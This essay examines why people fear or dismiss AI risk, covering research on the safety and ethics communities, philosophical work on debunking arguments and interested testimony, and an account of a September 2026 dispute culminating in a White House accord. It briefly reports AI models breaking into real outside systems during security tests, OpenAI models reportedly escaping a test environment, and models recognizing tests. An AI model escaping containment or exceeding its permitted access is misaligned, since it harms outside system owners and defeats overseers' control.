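In one account, students in an introductory data science course had to predict insurance risk from medical records and were told to delete people whose data were too unusual. Raman and colleagues noticed that they themselves belonged to the groups they were deleting. The assignment included a discussion question about the people removed, but a program graded the work, so they couldn't object and still finish it. They assumed that their unease came from inexperience and that their professors had already considered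 the problem. A later project ranked students by their models' accuracy, which gave them another reason to put the worry aside.

The story is about harm to minorities, so we don't learn what the three students think about extinction. But it shows how an ordinary computer science course can teach people to ignore a worry without anyone arguing against it. A student uneasy about building very powerful AI could learn to ignore that worry in the same way. The paper is therefore better evidence about mainstream machine learning than about critical scholars, although we can't infer from three students who felt out of place how the course affected everyone else.

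Raman and colleagues eventually found a research community where they felt that others valued their ideas. They recommend treating one's emotions as signals of real harm. If a safety researcher recommended treating dread as a signal of real danger, skeptics would object that a frightened community could frighten itself further. The objection has some merit in both cases. A feeling can draw attention to a problem, but someone still has to check whether the problem exists. That check is fairly easy for the insurance model, because researchers can measure whether it works worse for kinds of people missing from its training data.

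### Two communities on one map

One study does apply a single method to two communities. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They called a paper pure safety or pure ethics if it contained terms from only one list, and mixed if it contained terms from both.

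The two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. Only 609 papers were mixed. Among people with more than one paper, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within one community. If two groups of equal size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. More than 85% of the links between the fields came from just 5% of papers.

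This separation could help keep a disagreement going, because people who rarely work together have fewer chances to change each other's minds. It could also result from the disagreement, or from different training. The divide is less complete than the headline figure suggests, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists.

The study provides little evidence about who fears extinction. Roytburg and Miller counted work on making AI systems robust as safety research, and an engineer can do that work without worrying about a takeover. They also left out papers that had appeared only online, where much of the work on extinction first appears. Their filter removed about 94% of the papers, so the study excludes most mainstream AI research. Safety and ethics researchers both think that AI companies are too careless, so the study compares two groups of worried people.

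### Why the worried get more attention

A belief that seems normal doesn't seem to need an explanation. When a student says that AI may kill everyone, her parents want to know where she got the idea, but they are less likely to ask her brother how he came to assume that it won't. Scholars can make the same mistake even when they don't want to embarrass anyone. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. But Navaie examined no papers from the rest of AI, so we can't tell whether alignment researchers check one another's work less than other AI researchers do.

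People who worry about AI risk are also easier to study. Anyone can read years of their arguments on LessWrong, including embarrassing ones such as Roko's Basilisk. A similar argument among a company's engineers would stay in private messages. Companies also control what their employees publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If so, outsiders who study only what companies publish will find more optimism than the staff feel.

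Access can't be the whole explanation, because a scholar could study accelerationists' manifestos, podcasts and social media arguments much as Ahmed and colleagues studied the forums. Critics have analyzed accelerationists' writing, as Oldenburg and Papyshev do in comparing three groups, but have paid less attention to how people become accelerationists and why they remain so.

Ahmed and colleagues give a more defensible reason to study a group, which is its influence. They think policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to the AI safety community for answers. Frazier (2024) was less sure in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, written the same spring, after a group of senators published plans for AI that drew attention for their focus on innovation. Whoever is right, the companies that build AI have at least as much influence over it as the safety community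 does. A scholar who chose subjects by their influence would want to study the people at these companies who think AI will go well.

The scholars have sides too. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of the First Monday issue on AI and power, who write that mainstream computer science seems "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". According to the notes for an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Ahmed thinks the safety community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". On the other side, Yampolskiy acknowledges that he would benefit if his field flourished. He suggests having juries of scientists from other fields judge the evidence. Such juries would be a good idea for studies of the two camps as well.

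Scholars' training may affect which camp they study, and how, as much as their sympathies do. People who know how to study a community mostly come from sociology, anthropology and related fields, which also produce many of the critics who focus on present harms. Safety researchers more often come from computer science or philosophy, where people learn to find flaws in arguments. This difference may help explain why there is a cultural study of the people worried about AI risk but a list of errors for the skeptics, and why the critical scholars have written about themselves.

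Princeton CITP mentions a second project by Ahmed and her colleagues on how alignment researchers work. It would add to the research on people worried about AI risk. LUMA's *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* announces new fieldwork by Ahmed on the utopias and dystopias that American AI engineers imagine. If she includes engineers who expect a utopia, she may produce the kind of study that is missing.

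### How to count the studies

There seems to be no published count of how many studies examine each camp, so the imbalance is only a plausible impression. Researchers could test it with a method like Roytburg and Miller's, searching databases in sociology, anthropology, communication and computer science for studies of what people believe about AI's dangers and excluding papers about the dangers themselves. Two people who didn't know what result the researchers expected would then read each study and record which camp it examined, how its authors explained that camp's beliefs, and whether they shared those beliefs.

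Choosing search terms would be the hardest part of this comparison. People who worry about AI risk can be found under names such as "effective altruism", "longtermism" and "AI safety community". Most people who aren't worried don't think of themselves as a group, so they have no name to search for. A simple keyword search would therefore find many studies of the worried but miss, for example, an ethnography of a chip company with one chapter on why its engineers dismiss talk of doom. A better search would begin with every interview study or ethnography of people who work on AI, and then check which of them included questions about catastrophe.

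The totals would also need a baseline, because twenty studies would be a lot for a movement with a few thousand active members but very few for everyone who works in machine learning. Researchers could divide the number of studies by the size of each group, or by how often newspapers mention it. They could also compare the kinds of explanation that scholars give. If scholars usually explain worry by friends and forums, and lack of worry by money or ignorance, they are breaking the symmetry rule even if they have studied both groups equally often.

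## Does explaining a belief count against it?

Even if researchers ran all the missing studies and learned exactly why each person fears AI or doesn't, we still wouldn't know whether AI is dangerous. The researchers might find, for example, that one engineer is calm because of her salary and one campaigner is afraid because of his friends.

Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis's Bulverism is one form of it. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) explains that a claim's origin can be informative without settling whether the claim is true. Ward's *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (2010) traces the usual explanation of why this is a fallacy to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 distinguished how people discover an idea from how they justify it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of benzene came to him in a daydream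 about a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, so the daydream doesn't count against it.

### When an origin matters

The origin of a belief can be relevant to whether it is true, though. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of someone with good eyesight who sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away in daylight. People are almost always right in these conditions, so the origin of the belief that the cat is on the mat is a good reason to think it true.

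A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. If we learn that a friend got a belief from the toy, we can no longer treat the friend's confidence as evidence, but we haven't learned that the belief is false. To conclude that, we would need to know that its source is wrong more often than right, which Klement calls being anti-reliable. He thinks such sources are rare. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe.

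A debunking argument therefore has to identify what caused a belief, then show that the same cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. If an AI company hired only people who were calm about extinction, its staff would be calm however dangerous AI was, so their calm would not be evidence that AI is safe, though some of them might still have excellent arguments. In the AI dispute, most people who offer such explanations only identify a cause.

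### Cohen, White and Vavova on upbringing

People can also turn this kind of argument on themselves. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2000) asked how he could remain a radical egalitarian knowing he owed that belief to a communist upbringing in Montreal. He imagined twins separated at birth, one raised Presbyterian and the other Catholic. When they meet, each realizes that she would probably have the other's faith if they had switched homes.

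Cohen turned the problem into an argument. It is irrational to believe something over a rival claim if you know you have no good reason to prefer it. You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than your opponents'. Many people can see that they disagree with their opponents because of their upbringing and not because they have better grounds, so their beliefs are irrational. Cohen found the premises hard to fault but wasn't sure the argument was sound, because we don't usually consider such people irrational. Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that it is fallacious. The argument doesn't threaten every inherited belief, since someone raised to think the earth is round can point to overwhelming evidence.

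Academic training can raise the same problem. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He came to accept a distinction between statements true because of what their words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of how the world is. Most of his generation at Harvard, where the philosopher W. V. O. Quine taught, rejected the distinction. Cohen had studied Quine's arguments against it closely and found them weak, but he suspected he would have found them strong if he had gone to Harvard.

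According to Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), White thinks in *You just believe that because* (2010) that Cohen's worry is really about disagreement. On White's view, the worry comes from able people at Harvard having reached the opposite conclusion, and explaining how each group got there adds nothing to it. White also doubts that we need independent proof of our own reliability before trusting our reasoning, since nobody could have such proof for everything they believe.

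Vavova replies that an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would dissent, but anyone who found out would have reason to doubt their own beliefs. She imagines an experiment in which you read data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to bias half the participants toward one reading of the data. You can't reasonably answer that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the lucky half. The experimenters can dismiss the same worry about themselves, because they have no evidence that anyone biased them.

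Vavova concludes that we should lower our confidence to the extent that we have good reason to think we are mistaken. That reason must be independent of the disputed belief and the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error isn't enough, so her rule doesn't lead to the general skepticism that White wanted to avoid. She thinks Cohen probably should have become less confident, because he considered the two universities equally good and one of them must have led its students to the wrong view. He could have kept his confidence if he had known, for instance, that Quine was so charismatic that Harvard students were especially likely to follow him.

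Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, would first ask whether Oxford led Cohen to break his own standards of reasoning or gave him different ones. Cohen would have broken his standards if, for example, he accepted arguments from his teachers that he would have rejected from strangers. In that case, he is like a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel and then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair her judgment without her knowing. She should doubt her calculation even if it is correct. But if Oxford gave Cohen different standards and he applied them well, Elga thinks he may keep his confidence and consider himself lucky.

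Computer scientists could easily be in Cohen's position. One of two twins with the same degree might join a group of safety researchers and come to fear AI, while the other joins a laboratory where hardly anyone fears it. Under Vavova's rule, both should become less confident if they have no independent reason to trust one group more. A better forecasting record would be such a reason, but superforecasters and specialists have been about equally accurate so far. If one twin trusts theoretical arguments and the other wants evidence of dangerous behavior, like the two groups in the eight-week forecasting study, they have different standards. Elga's view may then allow both to stay as confident as they were, even though they can't both be right.

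### What an interested witness's word is worth

Most people can't check the technical arguments about AI and have to rely on what experts tell them. How much a statement should change our minds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely someone is to make the statement if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose the risk from AI is either low or high, and we initially think these equally likely. A researcher at an AI company will either dismiss the risk or warn of it. Her job pushes her toward dismissal, but she also responds to the facts, so she dismisses the risk with probability 0.9 if it is low and 0.7 if it is high. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Her dismissal is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely if the risk is low, so it raises the probability that the risk is low only from 50% to 56%. A warning from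 her is 0.3/0.1, or 3, times as likely if the risk is high, so it raises the probability that the risk is high from 50% to 75%.

A safety researcher whose salary depends on the danger would be the mirror image.

| Speaker | Statement | Probability if the risk is low | Probability if the risk is high | What an even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researcher | Dismissal | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% that it is low |
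| Company researcher | Warning | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% that it is high |
| Safety researcher | Warning | 0.7 | 0.9 | 56% that it is high |
| Safety researcher | Dismissal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% that it is low |

When a speaker has an interest in making a claim, her making it is weak evidence, but it still counts slightly in the claim's favor. If the company researcher would dismiss the risk with probability 0.9 whatever the facts, her dismissal would not be evidence either way, and our estimate would stay at 50%. It would be evidence of danger only if she were more likely to dismiss a high risk than a low one. This can happen, but a critic who likens AI companies to tobacco companies would have to show that AI companies offer more reassurance as their private evidence gets worse.

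Statements against interest deserve more weight, and courts have long treated them as more trustworthy than ordinary hearsay. This is consistent with Klement's point that it would be a fallacy to infer that a politician is right about gun control because her position cost her campaign contributions. 75% is far from proof, and the 3-to-1 ratio depends on the researcher being more likely to warn when the risk is high. The politician's sacrifice suggests that she is sincere, not that she knows more than her opponents. Similarly, a brave researcher's warning is no evidence of high risk if the researcher would warn just as often when the risk was low.

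We also need to decide what someone's interest is before we hear what they say. A warning from Anthropic's chief executive serves his interest if warnings attract customers and investors, but goes against it if they drive investors away. Anyone who waits until afterward to decide which is true can always find a reason to discount unwelcome testimony. Someone who leaves a company, as Hinton left Google, loses one interest but may gain others, such as an audience that likes warnings.

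Weak evidence can add up. If ten company researchers formed their opinions independently and all dismissed the risk, the combined ratio would be about 12 to 1, and the probability that the risk was low would rise to about 93%. If they all got their opinion from the same manager, their ten dismissals would be hardly stronger evidence than one.

### Correcting for who speaks up

The 3-to-1 ratio applies to a researcher we chose before knowing her opinion, not to one we heard about because she gave a warning. Suppose a reporter interviews ten company researchers and writes a story if at least one of them is alarmed. With the same invented numbers, and independent opinions, the chance of a story is 65% if the risk is low and 97% if it is high. The story alone should therefore raise our probability that the risk is high only from 50% to 60%. If the reporter interviews 100 people, at least one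 warning is almost certain whether the risk is high or low, so the story provides almost no evidence.

It would be much more useful to know how many of the 100 were alarmed, since we would expect about 10 if the risk were low and 30 if it were high.

Employers can distort the count in the other direction. Suppose the risk is high, so that 70 of the 100 researchers are calm and 30 are worried. If half of the calm ones speak publicly but only a tenth of the worried ones do, the public hears 35 reassurances and three warnings. About 92% of the voices are calm, compared with 70% of the researchers. Dividing the 35 by a half and the three by a tenth would recover the original numbers, but in practice nobody knows these rates. An anonymous survey can help, but only if worried and calm people are about equally likely to answer it.

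The same corrections apply to safety researchers. A skeptic who keeps quiet to avoid losing friends or a grant isn't counted, and one who publicly leaves the field in disgust may get more attention than colleagues who stay.

### If both sides are equally compromised

In the invented example, if a company researcher dismisses the risk and a safety researcher warns of it, their statements cancel out exactly. That returns us to our starting estimate, which need not be 50%. Someone who had other grounds for giving a 10% chance that the risk is high should still give 10%.

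One response is to suspend judgment. People who distrust the experts can't avoid relying on them by turning to the arguments, because the same experts decide which arguments to develop and publish. Cohen makes the related point that if you know a deeper case for your own side than for the other, you should remember that your opponents probably know an equally deep case for theirs. Readers without training may also mistake a fluent argument for a sound one. Egan and Elga (2005) consider the extreme case in *I can't believe I'm stupid*. They argue that people who learn that their judgment on a subject is anti-reliable can only suspend it, because believing the opposite would be another of their own judgments.

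But it is unclear what it means to suspend judgment about a probability. A 50% chance that AI will kill everyone is hardly a neutral estimate. Someone who declines to name any number still has to act as though the danger were large or small, for example when voting on whether companies may keep building more powerful systems.

The alternative is to set testimony aside and examine the arguments. An argument's validity and the truth of its premises don't depend on who offers it or what they earn. A reader can check whether a model broke into another company's systems, or whether a forecast came true, without trusting anyone's motives. Likewise, the pilot who suspects hypoxia doesn't have to remain undecided about her fuel, because she can radio the ground and ask someone to redo the calculations. Yarandi defends a similar response in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. In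 what he calls gray cases, where a belief's origin is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up, he thinks the worry gives the believer a practical reason to investigate further.

This approach also has drawbacks. A reader who ignores all testimony loses some information, because experts know things that they can't easily put into an argument, and 56% is still better than 50%. The reader's own politics and friends may also affect which arguments seem convincing.

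When people can check a claim, examining the evidence is clearly better than suspending judgment. Nobody can yet check whether society would notice a dangerous AI in time to stop it, so it makes sense to keep a wide range of estimates for that.

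## What would an even-handed account of the September 2026 dispute look like?

In September 2026 the dispute about AI risk reached the White House, and nearly everyone who joined in had a theory about why someone else was worried or calm. An account of that month that treats all of them alike has to meet six requirements:

1. State each party's belief as precisely as the others'. "We are all doomed" and "AI is perfectly safe" are easy to mock, and hardly any of the people involved said either.
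2. Ask about the same causes for every party. Anyone who looks up a worried researcher's old scholarships should also look up a calm investor's shares.
3. Count evidence as a possible cause of every party's belief, including the belief that seems to be wrong.
4. Look for people who had the supposed cause but didn't form the belief.
5. Check that the cause came before the belief.
6. Explain the people who changed sides. If someone's job and politics stayed the same while their opinion changed, neither can be the whole explanation.

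### From the summer's incidents to the accord

People at the AI companies were talking about slowing down well before September. In June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, but that it wouldn't pause alone because less cautious developers could then catch up. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and that they wrote after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

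More incidents became public over the summer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

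Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. By the next day, his post had more than 115 million views. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), his colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell".

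On September 12, the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

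Late that night, the investor David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop" (a psychological operation). He had been President Trump's AI adviser until March and, according to the watchdog Revolving Door Project, went on to co-chair the president's council on science and technology.

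On September 14, Trump telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference and put him on speaker. Trump said that "the AI will not be taking over the rest of the world" and that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, 2026). He blamed the calls to slow down on politics or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

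Officials then blamed effective altruism in particular. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) also reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Sacks considered groups linked to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On September 15, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published his own account of a campaign behind the resignation, and the next day Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it, as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

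On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Their commitments were voluntary.

### What each party believed

Coxon expects the laboratories to soon build "superhuman systems" that can "acquire real power and resources" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). His most quoted sentence, about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, describes what he thinks the people building AI believe could happen and doesn't give a probability of his own. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

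Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also thinks people could lose control of it, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposes improving AI models more slowly so that work on preventing disasters can keep up. Trump's allies call him the face of "doomerism", but he criticized doomerism himself that January in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), using the word for the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, for "quasi-religious" thinking about AI. Altman said only that progress would remain fast but should be slower than it could be.

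Trump said on the telephone that AI won't take over the world and that the warnings are a hoax, meaning that the people who give them are dishonest. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Huang rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", but he didn't call them a hoax. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel out of control.

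Sacks mostly argued that China would catch up if American companies slowed down. Someone could accept this objection to the policy and still think AI is very dangerous. Amodei accepts a version of it. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

Two of the commentators who attacked Coxon's community accepted that he might believe what he said. Goertzel, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), says that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". The Chinese edition of Duncan's essay on the rationalists, 虎嗅网's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), also allows that the warning may be sincere. Its main complaint is that the people who evaluate AI and those whose work they evaluate belong to the same circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. The remedies it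 proposes, such as compulsory declarations of interest and independent replication of results, would be sensible whether or not AI is dangerous.

### How they explained one another

Trump's side attributed concern about AI risk mostly to ideology. In late September, a memo by one of his political advisers began circulating in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", and named Amodei among its builders. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, report in *Scoop* that Amodei has insisted he isn't a member of the movement and that his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term. Anthropic has been trying to distance itself from the movement, so these denials aren't strong evidence, but neither is a family connection to a foundation.

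The attack on effective altruism also came from the left. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) considers the movement's excesses far worse than its pessimism about AI. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous, and that its claims about AI safety were "bullshit". Curi and Caputo mention that the donor had invested in an AI company but, sensibly, don't claim that this explains the donor's opinion.

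Other critics explained the company heads' behavior by money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf's charge is more careful than the claim that warnings are advertising, because he uses money to explain why Amodei doesn't do more, not why he is afraid. Berkowitz also suggests a political motive. Senators were talking about a ban, and putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

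The administration's opponents explained its behavior in much the same way. Forlini (2026) writes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that officials feared losing ground to China and feared a slowdown that could sink the stock market, which AI companies' shares had lifted. Forlini adds that attacking effective altruism was a way to discredit public anxiety before it led to laws.

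The administration itself makes the argument about China, while the fear for the stock market is Forlini's characterization. Trump's words make that fear plausible. In the same call, he said that data centers "make people wealthy" and described AI as "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years" (The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*). But a president can be enthusiastic about an industry without lying about its dangers, just as Amodei can sell AI without lying about them.

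Reporters treated the prominent skeptics as interested parties too. Scribner ends the article about the telephone call by noting Nvidia's "enormous stake" in AI. Gizmodo (2025) describes a New York Times investigation that found Sacks had more than 430 investments in AI and cryptocurrency companies while advising the president on both.

### The same causes for every party

The table covers five possible causes for each of four parties. "Documented" means there is good evidence that the possible cause was present, not that it produced anyone's belief. "Alleged" means someone has claimed it was present, but on weaker evidence, and "unexamined" means none of the accounts discussed here looked into it.

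| Party | Prior ideology | Money | Career | Politics | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Alleged: support from effective altruists before he worked on AI | Documented: gave up Anthropic shares, kept OpenAI shares | Alleged: wanted to become an advocate | Alleged: part of a political ploy | Documented: cites models that recognize tests, and the summer's break-ins |
| Company heads | Alleged: Amodei helped build effective altruism | Documented: Anthropic's share sale, OpenAI's postponed one | Documented: Amodei worked on AI risk before Anthropic existed | Alleged: an election ploy, or an escape from harsher laws | Documented: break-ins by their own models, and faster progress |
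| Administration | Documented: "Americanism" and the race with China | Alleged: fear for the stock market | Unexamined | Documented: earlier quarrels with Anthropic | Unexamined |
| Skeptical commentators | Unexamined | Documented: Sacks's investments, Nvidia's chip sales | Unexamined | Documented: Sacks's work for Trump | Unexamined |

These labels are judgments, and another reader might change a few of them. But all five unexamined cells belong to people who dismissed the danger or attacked those who warned of it. Investigators have gone through Coxon's life since 2021, while no one has looked into Goertzel's in the same way. He has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, which could easily have shaped his view of people who want to stop that work.

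The gap in the last column matters most. Coxon told reporters what he had seen when they asked, but nobody seems to have asked Huang or Sacks which of the summer's incidents they had studied and why they weren't alarmed. They might have had a good answer, such as that the companies had noticed and disclosed the break-ins, or that they agreed with Jerry Kaplan that a model that finishes its assigned task has shown no goals of its own. Without such answers, worried people appear to be responding to evidence and calm people to money and politics, but that impression may come only from the questions reporters chose to ask.

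Both sides have well-documented financial interests in AI, so money can't easily explain why they disagree. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all run or chair businesses that build AI, and all four endorsed a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg's company also builds AI, but he opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A more detailed theory of financial motives might do better. For example, Nvidia sells AI chips, so it could lose sales if everyone trained models more slowly, whereas a laboratory might save money. But a theory about who would profit from a slowdown would still have to explain what each of them thinks about the danger.

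### Coxon's past and his shares

Coxon's critics and defenders both emphasize facts about him that seem to settle whether to believe him. The critics point to his past. Goertzel writes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two funds run by effective altruists. In 2022 Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main donors. Goertzel takes that figure from another organization's reading of the foundation's filings and concedes that it is "online gossip at this point", because the records naming recipients no longer seem to be public.

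Coxon began working on large models only afterward, so if Goertzel is right, the order of events fits his theory. On this account, Coxon was a worried effective altruist who entered the industry to change it from the inside, as the movement's career advisers recommend. He would then have interpreted "whatever he saw inside those companies" in light of beliefs he already held.

But the fellowship and the scholarship don't show what Coxon believed in 2022. Newspeak House's donors may have had no influence on its fellows. A scholarship for people who care about the long-term future would probably go to someone who already cared about it, and someone can care about it without expecting AI to end it. Even if he was already worried, three years of training models could have made him more or less worried. His letters or posts from before he joined OpenAI would be much better evidence than his funding.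 It would also help to know what other recipients of the scholarship went on to do. If many of them now work at AI companies without sharing his worry, the scholarship doesn't explain much of it.

Goertzel was once director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, so he had close contact with worried people, but he didn't come to share their fear.

Coxon's defenders point out that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Because he gave up money to say what he said, it is hard to see his resignation as a way to enrich himself or his employer. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and a general slowdown would hardly help OpenAI's share price.

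The sacrifice is weaker evidence against Goertzel's theory. A committed effective altruist would give up the shares, and so would a researcher with no ideology who had just become frightened, so the likelihood ratio between these two explanations is close to one. The sacrifice does show that Coxon is probably sincere, but Goertzel had already granted that.

Whether someone orchestrated the resignation is a separate question. Coxon could have been sincere and still have planned the announcement with friends, and campaigners could have promoted it without planning it. Showing orchestration would require messages or payments from before September 8, and Goertzel has none. He infers orchestration from the timing and from the methods of a movement Coxon had been close to.

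Lichtenberg's comparison of Coxon's resignation with earlier ones also weakens the idea that the movement has a reliable method for getting attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. The same movement existed both times, but by September 2026 more than 70% of Americans opposed having a data center in their area, so Coxon had an audience that already disliked AI companies.

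Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible the more people hear it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea, make clear that this can happen with true warnings as well as false ones. So the 115 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right, or that anyone was orchestrating the attention behind the scenes.

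### The people who changed

Musk changed his position in less than a week. He dismissed Coxon's warning as a "psy-op", according to the Chinese edition of Duncan's essay, but by September 12 he agreed with Amodei. He ran the same companies and had much the same politics throughout, so neither can fully explain the change.

He may not have changed his mind about the danger. He had warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, and in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause. Perhaps he distrusted Coxon and trusted Amodei, or saw that a slowdown had become possible now that his rivals might join it. Self-interest could also explain his position, since a company behind the leaders benefits when everyone slows down, though Meta was behind too and Zuckerberg opposed the idea.

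Amodei changed his position more gradually. In June his company wanted the option of a slowdown, and in September he wanted an actual slowdown. His fear predates Anthropic, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he points to research on AI risk that he did in 2016. The company's profits can't explain what changed over the summer either, because it was competing for customers and investors the whole time.

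Amodei credits new evidence, saying that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer. But political pressure grew in the same months, and he published his essay four days after a resignation that had embarrassed his company. Some of his co-founders had signed the letter on pacing in July, so the idea had support at the top of Anthropic before Coxon made it urgent. A dated draft of the essay could show whether Amodei had also decided by then.

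Unlike most of the others, Sacks said in advance what would count against his theory. He would have to drop it if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. The test isn't very fair, though, because a company that sincerely wants a slowdown may still refuse to go first, as Anthropic had said in June. In September the two companies promised monitoring rather than a slowdown. Outside evaluators would get "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices and company laptops. Karpf doubts that even the monitoring will work, since banks obey their regulators only because the government can punish them.

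Sacks's theory also predates the September dispute and the warning from Coxon that he used it to explain. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), a Fortune article from the previous November, reports that Sacks was already blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public dislike of AI. He may have had good reasons for the theory then.

### From "hoax" to accord

Only 15 days passed between Trump's telephone call and the accord. His signature doesn't establish that he never believed it was a hoax, as someone who dislikes him might say, or that he listened and changed his mind, as someone who likes him might say.

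The accord's name also doesn't show that the administration now expected machines to surpass humanity. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

Trump could also have held the same belief throughout. He had denied that AI would take over the world, but he could still have thought it might help criminals break into banks. His government had already intervened in June, when it restricted one of Anthropic's models. Or he may have acted for political reasons. Members of Congress from both parties wanted rules, an election was five weeks away, and most Americans saw a real danger, according to the Politico poll. Voluntary commitments could calm voters and make a stricter law less likely. Two weeks earlier, Berkowitz had suspected the companies of wanting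 the same thing.

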